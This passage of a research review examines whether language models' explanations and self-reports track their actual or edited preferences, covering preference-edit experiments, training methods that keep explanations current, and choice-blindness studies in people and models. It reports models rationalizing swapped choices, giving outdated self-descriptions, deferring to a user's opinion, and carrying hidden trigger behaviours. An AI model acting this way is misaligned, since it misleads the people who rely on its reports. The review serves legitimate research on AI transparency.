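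The delay does not appear in every family of models. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the training on two of Google's Gemma-4 models, E4B and 31B, with 15 sampled configurations. In some of the 31B runs, choices scored at least 0.9 and the report-choice correlation reached at least 0.8. In every other run with choices that good, the correlation was 0.3 or lower. Reports that became accurate improved along with the choices, and the rest stayed poor, so more training on choices did not explain the difference between good and bad reports in Gemma-4. In both families, accurate reports appeared only in the largest model tested, and accurate choices did not guarantee them.

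### Where the network stores a preference

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 64 in Qwen3-32B, and what one layer adds can influence only the layers after it. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this is why the reports can fail. The model already has some machinery for putting information into words, and if training stores a new preference too late in the network, that machinery cannot use it. The preference can still affect the choice between "A" and "B", which needs less processing. On this explanation, accurate reports would appear once the preference is stored early enough.

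They first tested this by layer ablation. They removed the adapter from one layer after another, starting from the bottom or the top of the network, and measured how well the choices and reports still matched the target weights. In the checkpoint with accurate reports, performance changed five to six layers earlier than in the checkpoint with inaccurate ones. This fits the idea that the preference had moved to earlier layers as training went on. The pattern also appeared in the Gemma-4 31B model with accurate reports, which had no delay.

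Ablation shows only that early storage and accurate reports went together in these models, since many other things may have changed between checkpoints 1000 and 3000. The layer-freezing experiment is more persuasive because the researchers controlled where training could store the preference. They used Qwen3-14B, which had learned to choose but not to report accurately, and this time trained adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 of its 40 layers.

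Training at least the first ten layers brought the choices to a correlation of 0.75 or more with the targets. The reports were markedly better when only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers were trained than when training could also change later layers. So the 14-billion-parameter model was capable of accurate reports, and letting training change more of the network made them worse. When late layers are available, training on choices may put the preference there because nothing in the training rewards putting it elsewhere.

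Training fewer layers also means training fewer weights, which could have explained the improvement. To check, Atkinson and colleagues trained only the later layers. The report-choice correlation was about zero with the first 20 or more layers frozen, and negative with the first 5, 10 or 15 frozen. Since a smaller adapter did not help in the later layers, the position of the trained layers matters, not only their number.

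This may also explain the negative correlations in the smaller models. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that a preference can take two forms in the network, one in early layers that supports accurate reports and one in later layers that leads to inverted ones. The 14-billion-parameter model may learn both forms, while the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models may learn only the later one. The researchers do not know why a preference in later layers would produce inverted reports, or why more training moves the preference to earlier layers.

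If the storage account is right, poor explanations after a preference edit can result from which layers the developer trained, as well as from too little training or ability. An explanation that lags behind the model's choices therefore doesn't necessarily mean the edit is shallow, since the new preference could be equally firm in either set of layers. So far, though, the evidence for this account comes from models that choose on behalf of fictitious characters with five numerical tastes each.

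### Whether choices and reports use the same components

Sherburn and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers look for shared attribution, meaning signs that the same parts of a network produce both a model's behavior and its description of that behavior. Atkinson and colleagues ran a test of this kind. If it works, it can distinguish models that report accurately from models that don't, without anyone reading the reports. This would be useful where nobody can check what a model says about itself.

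They needed pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. They kept the two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model fixed and trained a very small adapter on top of each, using the choices of one new character and the same data and settings for both. The adapter on the early checkpoint typically learned to choose but not to report, while the one on the late checkpoint learned both. They kept the 32 pairs in which both models' choices matched the targets at 0.9 or better and the correlation between reports and choices was below 0.3 for one model and above 0.9 for the other.

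They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. They raised each small adapter from zero to full strength in seven steps and scored how much each of its components contributed to the resulting changes in the model's answers. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, then compared the two sets of scores using cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that choosing and reporting rely on the same components in the same proportions, and a value near 0 means that the two patterns have little in common.

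The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for those with inaccurate ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. The scores also peaked at different layers, as the storage account predicts. In the models with accurate reports, layer 38 was the most important for both choosing and reporting. In the others, layer 38 was still the most important for reporting, but layer 49 was the most important for choosing, which is too late for the preference to be used at layer 38.

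Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them with a direct intervention. They ranked the weight matrices that make up each small adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. These models also recovered more of the effect when the researchers picked matrices at random.

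Comparing ten randomly chosen pairs, without the selection rules, still gave a difference of 0.21 between the groups. The difference depended on the number of steps used to turn up the adapter. It was only 0.06 to 0.10 with one to three steps, but stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 with four or more.

The 32 pairs are not fully independent. Every model with accurate reports was built on the late checkpoint and every model with inaccurate reports on the early one, so any other difference between the checkpoints could also have affected the similarity scores. A follow-up avoids this problem by using only the early checkpoint, which described some of its 100 characters much more accurately than others. The characters it described more accurately tended to have higher similarity scores, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. Atkinson and colleagues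 treat this as tentative evidence, not a finding in its own right.

The test also works only on groups, because the two groups' scores overlap and some models with accurate reports had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat high similarity as good evidence of an accurate report but do not treat low similarity as strong evidence of an inaccurate one. An auditor with a single edited model would learn little from a low score.

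### Whether training installs a separate self-description

These accurate reports may not explain the choices. Training can teach a model a preference and, separately, a true description of that preference, as the earlier example of a risk-seeking model showed. Likewise, the model that chooses for Macbeth may have stored the fact that he likes high ceilings and repeat it without using the process that weighs ceiling height against floor area when it picks a condo.

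*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* uses the term "causal bypassing" for cases where training changes a model's report of a preference without acting through the preference itself. Betley and colleagues had already raised this possibility for their risk-seeking models. They could not tell whether the behavior led to the self-description or whether the two were "two different effects of the same training data".

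The difference matters most in situations a model's training didn't cover. A stored self-description is only as accurate as the training that supplied it, and no training can supply one for every situation.

Plunkett and colleagues accept that training on choices may, as a side effect, have disposed the models to report the right weights without any introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a similar possibility in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a critical review of several experiments on self-report. They say this experiment has strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but that the reports may still come from stored self-knowledge.

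Causal bypassing does occur, at least in a simpler setting. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report internal signals, such as how active a particular neuron was at a given word. The models' reports on new text correlated highly with the true values. The researchers then changed the neuron's activity while the model was running. A model that was reading the neuron should have reported the new value, but for neurons in late layers, the reports were mostly no better than chance. The models must therefore have been predicting the activity from other signals that usually accompany it. Including such changes in training removed most of the problem.

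These models were trained directly to report, which favored learning a shortcut. The models in the experiments by Plunkett and Atkinson had no such training, so the shortcut is less clearly available to them. Still, the result shows that a high correlation between a report and its subject is weak evidence that the subject caused the report.

Steering experiments support the objection in a different way, by showing that a model's choices and its self-description can change independently. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open-weight models while they played two gambling games and, separately, while they filled in questionnaires about personality and risk. In one game, the player turns over cards for reward at the risk of a loss. The researchers derived some steering directions from the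 model's own decisions in a game and others from descriptions of risk-taking or adventurous people. They compared the effects of each direction with those of random directions.

Directions built from a model's own choices changed its gambling by a median of 42 times the standard deviation for random directions. Their median effect on the questionnaires was 1.8 standard deviations, well within the range that the researchers attributed to chance. Directions built from descriptions shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the gambling in none. The researchers could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it gambled more, or the reverse, by combining a direction of each type with opposite signs.

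The choice-based directions had only 7% as much effect on the other gambling game, so they seem to have changed something narrow, such as how many cards to turn over, rather than a general taste for risk. If so, the edited model's description of itself as no more adventurous than before could still be accurate. Still, the study shows that a model's choices can change greatly without a change in how it describes itself.

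In the lottery setting, by contrast, Bozoukov and colleagues showed that a single steering vector, added at one layer, could reproduce the self-descriptions that fine-tuning had produced. Their work followed *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), which reported that fine-tuning with adapters can amount to adding one constant vector to the model's activations. If one vector is enough to produce both the risky choices and the words "risk-seeking", we need not assume that training installed them separately.

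But a shared vector is not enough to show that the model is describing its own choices. Lindsey illustrates the problem with an example about a different experiment. Suppose someone stimulates a model in a way that makes it say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" because of the question, then finish with "love" because of the stimulation. Similarly, a vector that pushes a model toward the idea of risk could make it both pick the riskier lottery and answer "risk" when asked about its preferences. The vector would cause both outputs, but the answer would not come from the choice or the process behind it.

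Random attribute weights make this explanation harder to apply. No single idea like "risk" could make a model report five different numbers correctly for each of 100 characters. The model would need to store each character's tastes somewhere, and Atkinson and colleagues' results suggest that, in the models with accurate reports, choices and reports draw at least partly on the same store. The most direct evidence comes from the experiment with the weight matrices. When the researchers selected matrices only for their importance in choosing, those matrices also restored much of the adapter's effect on the reports, and far fewer were needed in the models that reported accurately.

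How far this answers the objection depends on what a report is supposed to track. It will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether the model observes itself weighing up two condos, because the choice and the report could both come from the same stored preference. But it may be enough for a developer who wants to know what an edit has changed. If the payment model's patience and its description of itself as patient come from the same place, a later edit that removes the patience there should also remove the description.

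Atkinson and colleagues have not yet run that test on a finished model. The test would use only the model's choices to find the part of the network that holds one taste, and then reverse that taste. If Macbeth starts to choose low ceilings, the model should also start to report that he dislikes high ones, while its reports on his other four tastes stay the same. If only that one report changed, it would be hard to attribute the change to a separately stored description. The test would be easiest in the kind of model they studied, with simple preferences that add up and adapters small enough to search. It is still unclear whether the same method could find a value that a model has learned through ordinary training and that nobody has written down as five numbers.

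## Training explanations to keep up with changed behavior

Training on choices alone often leaves a model's reports inaccurate, so a developer might train the model directly on correct explanations of its behavior. Those explanations usually come from tests on an earlier copy of the model. If a preference edit or a side effect of other training then changes the model's behavior, the explanations become outdated, but the model may keep giving them.

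*Looking Inward* reports an early test of whether a model's predictions about itself keep up when its behavior changes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 30,000 questions about its own hypothetical answers, such as what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be. They then changed its behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further questions about itself. On held-out prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, so they had only partly followed the change. The predictions were also about surface features of short answers, not the reasons for them.

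### Asking what would happen without a hint

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to answer a question that is closer to an explanation. They gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a cue, such as "Hint: A", and asked, "if the cue were removed, how would your answer change?" The model had to say either that its answer would stay the same or which letter it would change to. Running the model without the cue shows whether the reply is right. A correct reply has a limited kind of causal agreement, since it identifies whether the cue made a difference.

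The researchers trained a separate model for each of three tasks. The first used general-knowledge questions with hints. The second used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and the cue was an instruction that presented the post as a story about someone else. The third used requests that a model might refuse, and the cue described the user, for example as a sex education teacher or a helper in a children's homework program.

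The researchers recorded what the original model did with and without each cue and turned the results into correct explanations, which served as training labels. They then trained the model to minimize

average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

In the first term, q is the question about the cue and e is the correct explanation of the original model's behavior. The term is small when the model in training gives that explanation a high probability. For an ordinary question x, the second term, the behavioral regularizer, compares the original model's probabilities p₀ for the answers y with the probabilities p from the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight λ on the second term was 1 in the main experiments.

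This training targets the model's explanations and is meant to leave its choices unchanged. That is roughly the reverse of the citizens' assembly edit, in which Mazeika and colleagues trained a model's choices while keeping its processing of ordinary text the same.

### Whether the explanations fit the old model or the new one

Even with the regularizer, the trained model answered some questions differently from the original. These questions can test whether its explanations describe its own behavior or the original model's. For example, the original model might answer A when the hint says A, and B without the hint. The correct explanation is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B with or without the hint, the correct explanation is that nothing would change. If the trained model gives that explanation, the explanation describes its current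 behavior, not that of the original model, which supplied the labels.

On held-out questions where the two explanations differed, the trained model gave the one that matched its current behavior 79% of the time for the hints, 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for the refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Refusals were harder because the behavior was a whole written response, which another model had to classify as refusing or complying. Cases where removing the cue would lead to a refusal were also so rare that the trained model never learned to predict them.

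Training may simply have made the model's behavior easier to explain. To check this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the trained model's behavior and explanations. On the hint task, the copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, the same rate at which the trained model had explained the original. The new behavior was therefore no easier for another model to learn to explain, yet the trained model explained it correctly about 88% of the time. Without explanation training, the original model was correct only 14% to 18% of the time across the three tasks, even with worked examples in the prompt.

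The researchers also found evidence inside the network that the parts of the computation that moved the answer tended to move the explanation too. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to the first question but not the second. Using activation patching, they copied the model's internal activity at one layer and one word from the first question into the second, and measured how far this moved the output toward the output for the first question. They did this while the model was answering and again while it was explaining. Across all the positions they tried, the effects on the answer and the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the regularizer, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without it and 0.20 in the original model.

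The result was weaker for the answer the model gives without the hint, which is the answer its explanation has to name. For that answer, the correlation appeared when activity was copied in one direction but not the other, and Guo and colleagues do not know why.

### Conditions for coupling

Coupling disappeared when the researchers dropped the regularizer, and the explanations then fitted the original model better than the current one. The model's behavior also drifted much further. Late in training, it matched the original both with and without the hint on about 54% of questions, compared with 86% when the regularizer was used. A very weak regularizer (λ of about 0.005) was enough to restore coupling.

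Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling depended on whether the labels stayed true of the model as it changed. They tested this by generating new labels at every training step, making a fixed share correct for the model's current behavior and the rest randomly wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct. At 60% or below, the explanations became poor descriptions of both the old and new behavior. The model's similarity to the original was roughly the same throughout, so the labels' accuracy seems to matter more than that similarity.

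However, the 70% figure should not be treated as a general threshold. In another experiment, the researchers replaced Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while keeping the model's behavior close to Qwen's. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of questions, yet coupling persisted even when all the labels came from Llama, though the accuracy of the self-explanations fell from 88% to 69%. Random errors may do more damage than another model's systematic ones. The 70% experiment also used a learning rate (the size of each training update) five times higher than usual, because even very noisy labels did little harm at the normal rate.

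The learning rate also had an effect that went against the researchers' hypothesis. At high rates, the gap between how well the explanations fitted the current model and how well they fitted the original grew wider, although both fits got worse. At the lowest rate they tried, there was no gap. High rates should have destroyed coupling, because they moved the model's behavior far from the behavior that the labels described. Guo and colleagues leave this as an open problem and suggest that large updates may push the model to reuse the machinery that produces its answers.

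Most of these experiments updated all of the model's weights. When the researchers trained adapters instead, coupling appeared only in fairly large ones, of rank 96 and above (rank measures an adapter's capacity). With smaller adapters, the model's behavior still drifted, but its explanations did not change to match. Many developers use small adapters because they take less compute to train, so they cannot assume they will get the same benefit.

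### Nonsense questions

In the experiments so far, the behavior changed by accident. Guo and colleagues came closest to a deliberate edit when they taught the model new behavior on invented questions, to which no model could have a prior answer. One asks which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen" and offers four made-up words as answers. The researchers mixed these questions, with answers but no explanations, into the usual explanation training on real questions with hints.

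The model explained its behavior correctly on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on, though it had never seen an explanation for any of them. A model with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions predicted this behavior only at chance. The ability to explain therefore extended to behavior the model had learned from answers alone.

On held-out nonsense questions, the figure was 79.8%, but a model could do fairly well on these by always saying that its answer would change without the hint. The questions have no right answer, and the model had not learned one. It followed the hint when there was one and otherwise spread its answers almost evenly over the four letters. Since the hint was random, it matched the model's own pick about a quarter of the time, so removing it would change the answer in roughly 75% of cases.

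However, a correct explanation also had to name the letter the model would pick without the hint. The original model, given examples in its prompt, did this only 23.8% of the time, often repeating the hint instead. The edited model could usually name its own arbitrary pick. This is a real ability, but the result does not show that a learned preference carried over to new items along with its explanation.

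The model may do this by working out its answer again. The question about the hint contains the whole original question, so the model could answer the original question while ignoring the hint, then report the result. Singh and colleagues note that the findings of *Looking Inward* are consistent with this kind of self-simulation. A model that simulates its own answers would keep up with almost any edit, because the edit changes the computation it runs. But the simulation would give the model its answer without the considerations that led to it.

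Ordinary training data produced similar results. The researchers mixed explanation training with chat logs, unusually warm replies, general web text or blunt refusals. Each addition shifted the model's behavior on the original tasks, and its explanations fitted the new behavior better than the old. In all these tests, though, explanation training continued while the behavior changed. A developer might instead edit a model long after its explanation training has ended. *Looking Inward* tested that situation and found that the predictions only partly followed the change.

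### Training reports of preferences

Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report how much each attribute counts, which is closer to a reason than Guo and colleagues' explanations of what would change an answer. They started with the edited versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that chose for 100 fictitious characters. They fine-tuned these models on correct reports of the five attribute weights for 50 of the characters, then tested them on the other 50. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results. The correlation between reports and choices rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini.

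Plunkett and colleagues used the target weights as training labels instead of the slightly different learned weights, because the differences probably reflected common sense, such as a leftover preference for larger condos. Training on the learned weights might have improved the reports just by teaching the models to mention these leftovers. The choice of labels also limits how high the scores could go. A model that reported every target perfectly would have scored no more than .84 or .87, the correlations between the learned weights and the targets.

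The training also improved reports of unedited preferences. For the 100 characters outside the preference edit, training on reports for the original characters raised the correlation from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini. The models had therefore learned something more general than the tastes of particular characters. Some of the gain may have come from learning to use the reporting scale. Training a control group of models on shuffled weights would show how much of the gain came from this.

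Here, Plunkett and colleagues edited the preferences first, then trained the explanations, and did not edit the preferences again. Their experiments therefore show that a developer can repair poor reports after an edit, but not that the repaired reports would stay accurate after another edit. This method also requires known weights, which a developer would have to estimate from the model's choices after an ordinary edit. That is feasible for five numerical attributes but much harder for values such as honesty or loyalty.

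### Reasoning traces that mention the cue

A developer can also avoid stale labels by making new ones throughout training. Hase and Potts (2026) did this for reasoning traces in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, though they did not edit the models' preferences first. As in Guo and colleagues' hint task, they inserted a cue into a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors one of the answers.

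The model answers a question with the cue, writing out a reasoning trace, and also answers it without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and answer from the first case and tries to predict the answer without the cue. The trace passes if the prediction is correct. Otherwise, the original model rewrites the trace to say openly whether the cue influenced its answer, until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed. Training then makes passing traces more likely and failing ones less likely. The process runs for up to six rounds, each scoring new traces from the current model. Hase and Potts also train on some of the model's answers to questions without cues to keep those answers stable, a purpose similar to that of Guo and colleagues' regularizer.

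They measured success with a score that combines the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches with its rate of false alarms:

score = √(share caught × (1 − false alarm rate))

If the simulator catches 64% of the cases and raises no false alarms, the score is 80%. Training raised the score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, a set of logic problems, the share of cases the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The score also improved on types of cue the model had not seen in training.

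One example involves a woman who ate the donut her husband was saving for breakfast. The user adds that they think it was no big deal, which makes the model agree. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its trace but did not say that this opinion had affected its answer. After training, it first argues in the trace that eating the donut was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gives the same answer as before. The training was meant to make the model admit what influenced its answer, even if it still defers to the user for poor reasons.

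The model learned a fairly specific skill. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect. When Hase and Potts replaced the cues with varied, related questions, prediction accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and on some datasets this was because the model's answers had become more consistent, not because its traces were more informative. Training on cues did not help with the varied questions, nor did training on those questions help with cues. The payment model might therefore learn to admit when a user's opinion has swayed it and still not mention the length of a delay.

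### From what would change to why

A model edited to prefer later payments might correctly predict that it would still take the later payment if the early one rose to $700, but then explain its choice by talking about ready cash, a reason that fits its behavior before the edit. Training on counterfactual questions rewards only the prediction, so the values a model cites as reasons may not keep up with its changed behavior even when its predictions do.

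Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on both kinds of statement, though without a preference edit. They collected examples of odd behavior from realistic conversations and changed the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's "max" and "min" parameters. They then trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to say whether a given change to a prompt would alter their own behavior. Both models improved on new cases, including hint tasks not used in training.

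Training the same models to explain their behavior in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but their confident, specific and often wrong claims misled strong ones. An edited model trained to give its reasons in prose may have the same problem, although these explanations concerned mistakes and quirks, which may be harder to explain than choices between two payments.

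Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has any advantage in predicting itself. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B that Qwen3-8B had trained on, and it predicted Qwen's behavior just as well. This matters for edits because predictions based only on facts learned in training should go out of date when the behavior changes. Guo and colleagues' comparison with a fresh copy suggests that models do have an advantage, as does *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which found that models explained themselves better than other models could, even more capable ones. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs, but they suggest that with such varied behavior, a model may need more data before any advantage shows. They did not change their models' behavior after training, which would have tested the point more directly.

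Another approach is to train self-reporting across many edited models at once. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a single adapter trained on a collection of fine-tuned models with known behaviors. When attached to a new model, the adapter is meant to make that model describe what it has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried it on models with seven hidden behaviors, such as switching to French after a rare string. Depending on the behavior, the adapter produced a correct report every time or never. For behaviors it almost never reported correctly, over 95% of its reports described a wrong behavior. Their own method trains a separate adapter for each edited model, using that model's fine-tuning data. It detected all seven behaviors and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

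## Explanations made up to fit a choice already made

Most developers who edit a model's choices will probably not also train its explanations. They will offer it two options and then ask why it picked the one it did. The reply may be a rationalization that supports the choice and makes the edit look more thorough than it is. Psychologists have studied rationalization in people for decades, and researchers have recently run similar experiments on language models. Those models were unedited, so applying the results to edited models requires some argument.

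### People explaining their choices

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked why, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it. This fits their view that people explain their choices with common-sense theories, which would count a stocking's weave, but not its place on a table, as a plausible reason to prefer it.

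Another of their experiments is closer to a preference edit. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name things, such as a detergent. Memorizing the word pairs doubled the rate at which students gave the intended answers, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. Almost no students cited the word pairs as a reason. They said things like "My mother uses Tide". That reason may have been partly true, since Nisbett and Wilson accept that the word pairs may have been only one of several causes, but no one could have learned from it what the experimenters had done.

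Adair and Spinner argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that the data from these studies are undermined by demand characteristics, the cues that lead participants to behave as they think an experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that introspection is about the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of that process, so a shopper who misses a cause has not necessarily introspected badly. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it does little to help someone who asks for a reason in order to learn what caused a choice.

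*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individual people explaining choices they had not made. The researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Counting every form of detection, including reports in later interviews, they noticed at most 26%. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

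Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found the reasons for real and swapped choices equally emotional, detailed and confident. Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, so their reasons could not have been about the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original. For example, one said they had chosen a solemn woman because she smiled.

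Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured pupil size in two experiments with 64 people and found that pupils widened on trials where their choice had been swapped, whether or not they reported the swap. They conclude that people often detect the swap but hesitate to say so, although some of their comparisons rest on few participants. Anyone who noticed the swap but still explained the choice was making up a reason, so people can rationalize a choice without being fooled.

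### Telling a model it chose the other option

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the experiment on people and models, using pairs of chatbot responses instead of faces. The 50 human participants acted as annotators, whose comparisons developers use to train models. On four of 20 pairs, the page asking for a justification presented the response the participant had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. However, only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped text. Another 34.5% fitted the response the participant had actually chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to fit either. Participants therefore failed to object far more often than they clearly made up a reason for the wrong response.

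For the language-model version, Wu showed fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, 200 pairs of responses. Each model picked the response it judged better and explained why. In the misattribution condition, the user then matter-of-factly referred to the other response as the model's choice and asked what made it stronger. The control condition used the same wording but named the response the model had actually picked. In the pressure condition, the user also named the model's actual choice but said the other response was much better and urged the model to reconsider.

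Nine of the fifteen models accepted the swapped choice as their own no more than 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive" and chose B for steering the discussion toward a solution. After being told it had preferred A, it praised A for addressing the user's request directly and criticized B for introducing a confusing tangent. DeepSeek-V3 rarely reversed itself this way, and had caught 99 of 100 swaps in a pilot.

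Models were much more likely to accept the other response when a user pressed them to, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4% across the thirteen models that received the intended version of this condition. Models that would not defend the other response as their own earlier choice usually gave up their actual choice under this pressure, so a firm attachment to their preference does not explain why they resisted in the misattribution condition.

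The models that caught the swap may simply have checked the conversation, which still contained their first answer and the reasons for it. Wu therefore ran a version in which the first answer was only a letter. Wu reports in the abstract that removing the earlier reasoning raised acceptance of the swap from near zero to over 50%, but that figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%. The rise was significant in only four of the fifteen models, and one model showed the opposite pattern. Six models caught nearly every swap with or without the reasoning, but they could still check the letter, so their success is not evidence of any deeper knowledge of their preferences.

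Wu also reports that models accepted more swaps when their initial preference was weak. The study counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the original human annotators, which is a rough proxy for how strongly the model favored a response. But if the pattern is real, it matters for edits, since many preference questions are close calls.

### Explaining a choice made at random

A sharper test is to ask for an explanation of a choice made for no particular reason. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, did this with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point and the model's internal state were identical in every run, so the model could not have settled on different options in different runs. Yet when later asked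 which option it had chosen, it gave answers spread across all ten.

Shkolnikov then picked an option by random sampling and put it into the conversation as the model's choice. The model's later reports matched that option about 99% of the time, and its explanations also fit whichever option had been picked. In a control condition, the prompt supplied both a secret choice and a reason for it (that the option was even-numbered), and the model repeated that reason.

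The control shows that a reason can remain available until the model is asked for it, at least if the reason is written in the prompt. Because the model could have read the reason from the prompt, the control does not show that it can report a reason it formed itself. The evidence on explanations is also more limited than the evidence on choices. Shkolnikov used one wording of the "why" question, scored the option named in the reply by a fixed rule, and does not report what percentage of explanations followed the choice.

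Still, this experiment resembles an edited model's situation more closely than Wu's does. In Wu's misattribution condition, the conversation contained evidence that the user was wrong. In this experiment, as after a preference edit, the conversation contains the choice and nothing that contradicts it.

### The pull of the model's own answer

Seeing its own answer also makes a model more confident in it. People show a similar tendency. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like options more after choosing them and less after rejecting them. Favoring an option more because one has already chosen it is called choice-supportive bias.

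In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is more likely to keep its first answer when it can see it. They did this by sometimes hiding the answer from the model, which no one can do with a person. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city, then let it answer again. The second prompt showed either its first answer or "xx" in its place, and could also include advice from another, fictitious model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when there was no advice. Seeing the first answer was enough to raise Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

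The bias nearly disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another model. Gemma then switched about equally often with the answer shown (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model treats its own visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it. If so, an edited model that has just printed "B" would be more confident in B when it starts its explanation than it was before it answered. Extending the result to explanations by edited models is an inference, because the experiment used factual questions and collected no explanations.

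The bias has limits, because models do change some answers that appear as their own, at least when the answers are plainly wrong. In another task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It then changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the display showed its real answer.

### Whether explanations draw on the same evidence

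All of these experiments alter the choice or what the model is shown of it. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) left the choices unchanged and compared which words in a question influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation. The study collected over 85,000 multiple-choice answers from two small Llama models, with about five explanations for each answer. It used two methods to estimate each word's influence. LIME hides words at random and measures how the probability of the output changes. Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) calculates influence from the model's internal sensitivities.

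For each answer and explanation, they ranked the words by influence and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (m × (m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words. Suppose only four words of the payment question count, and they rank "$850", "months", "$600", "today" by influence on the answer. If they rank "$600", "months", "$850", "today" by influence on the explanation, "$850" and "$600" have each moved two places. The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2.

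The researchers found average correlations of 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with LIG across models and datasets. Explanations of the same answer also varied a good deal. With LIME, for the larger model on one set of commonsense questions, the least consistent of five explanations averaged 0.05 and the most consistent 0.32. Whether the answer was correct made almost no difference.

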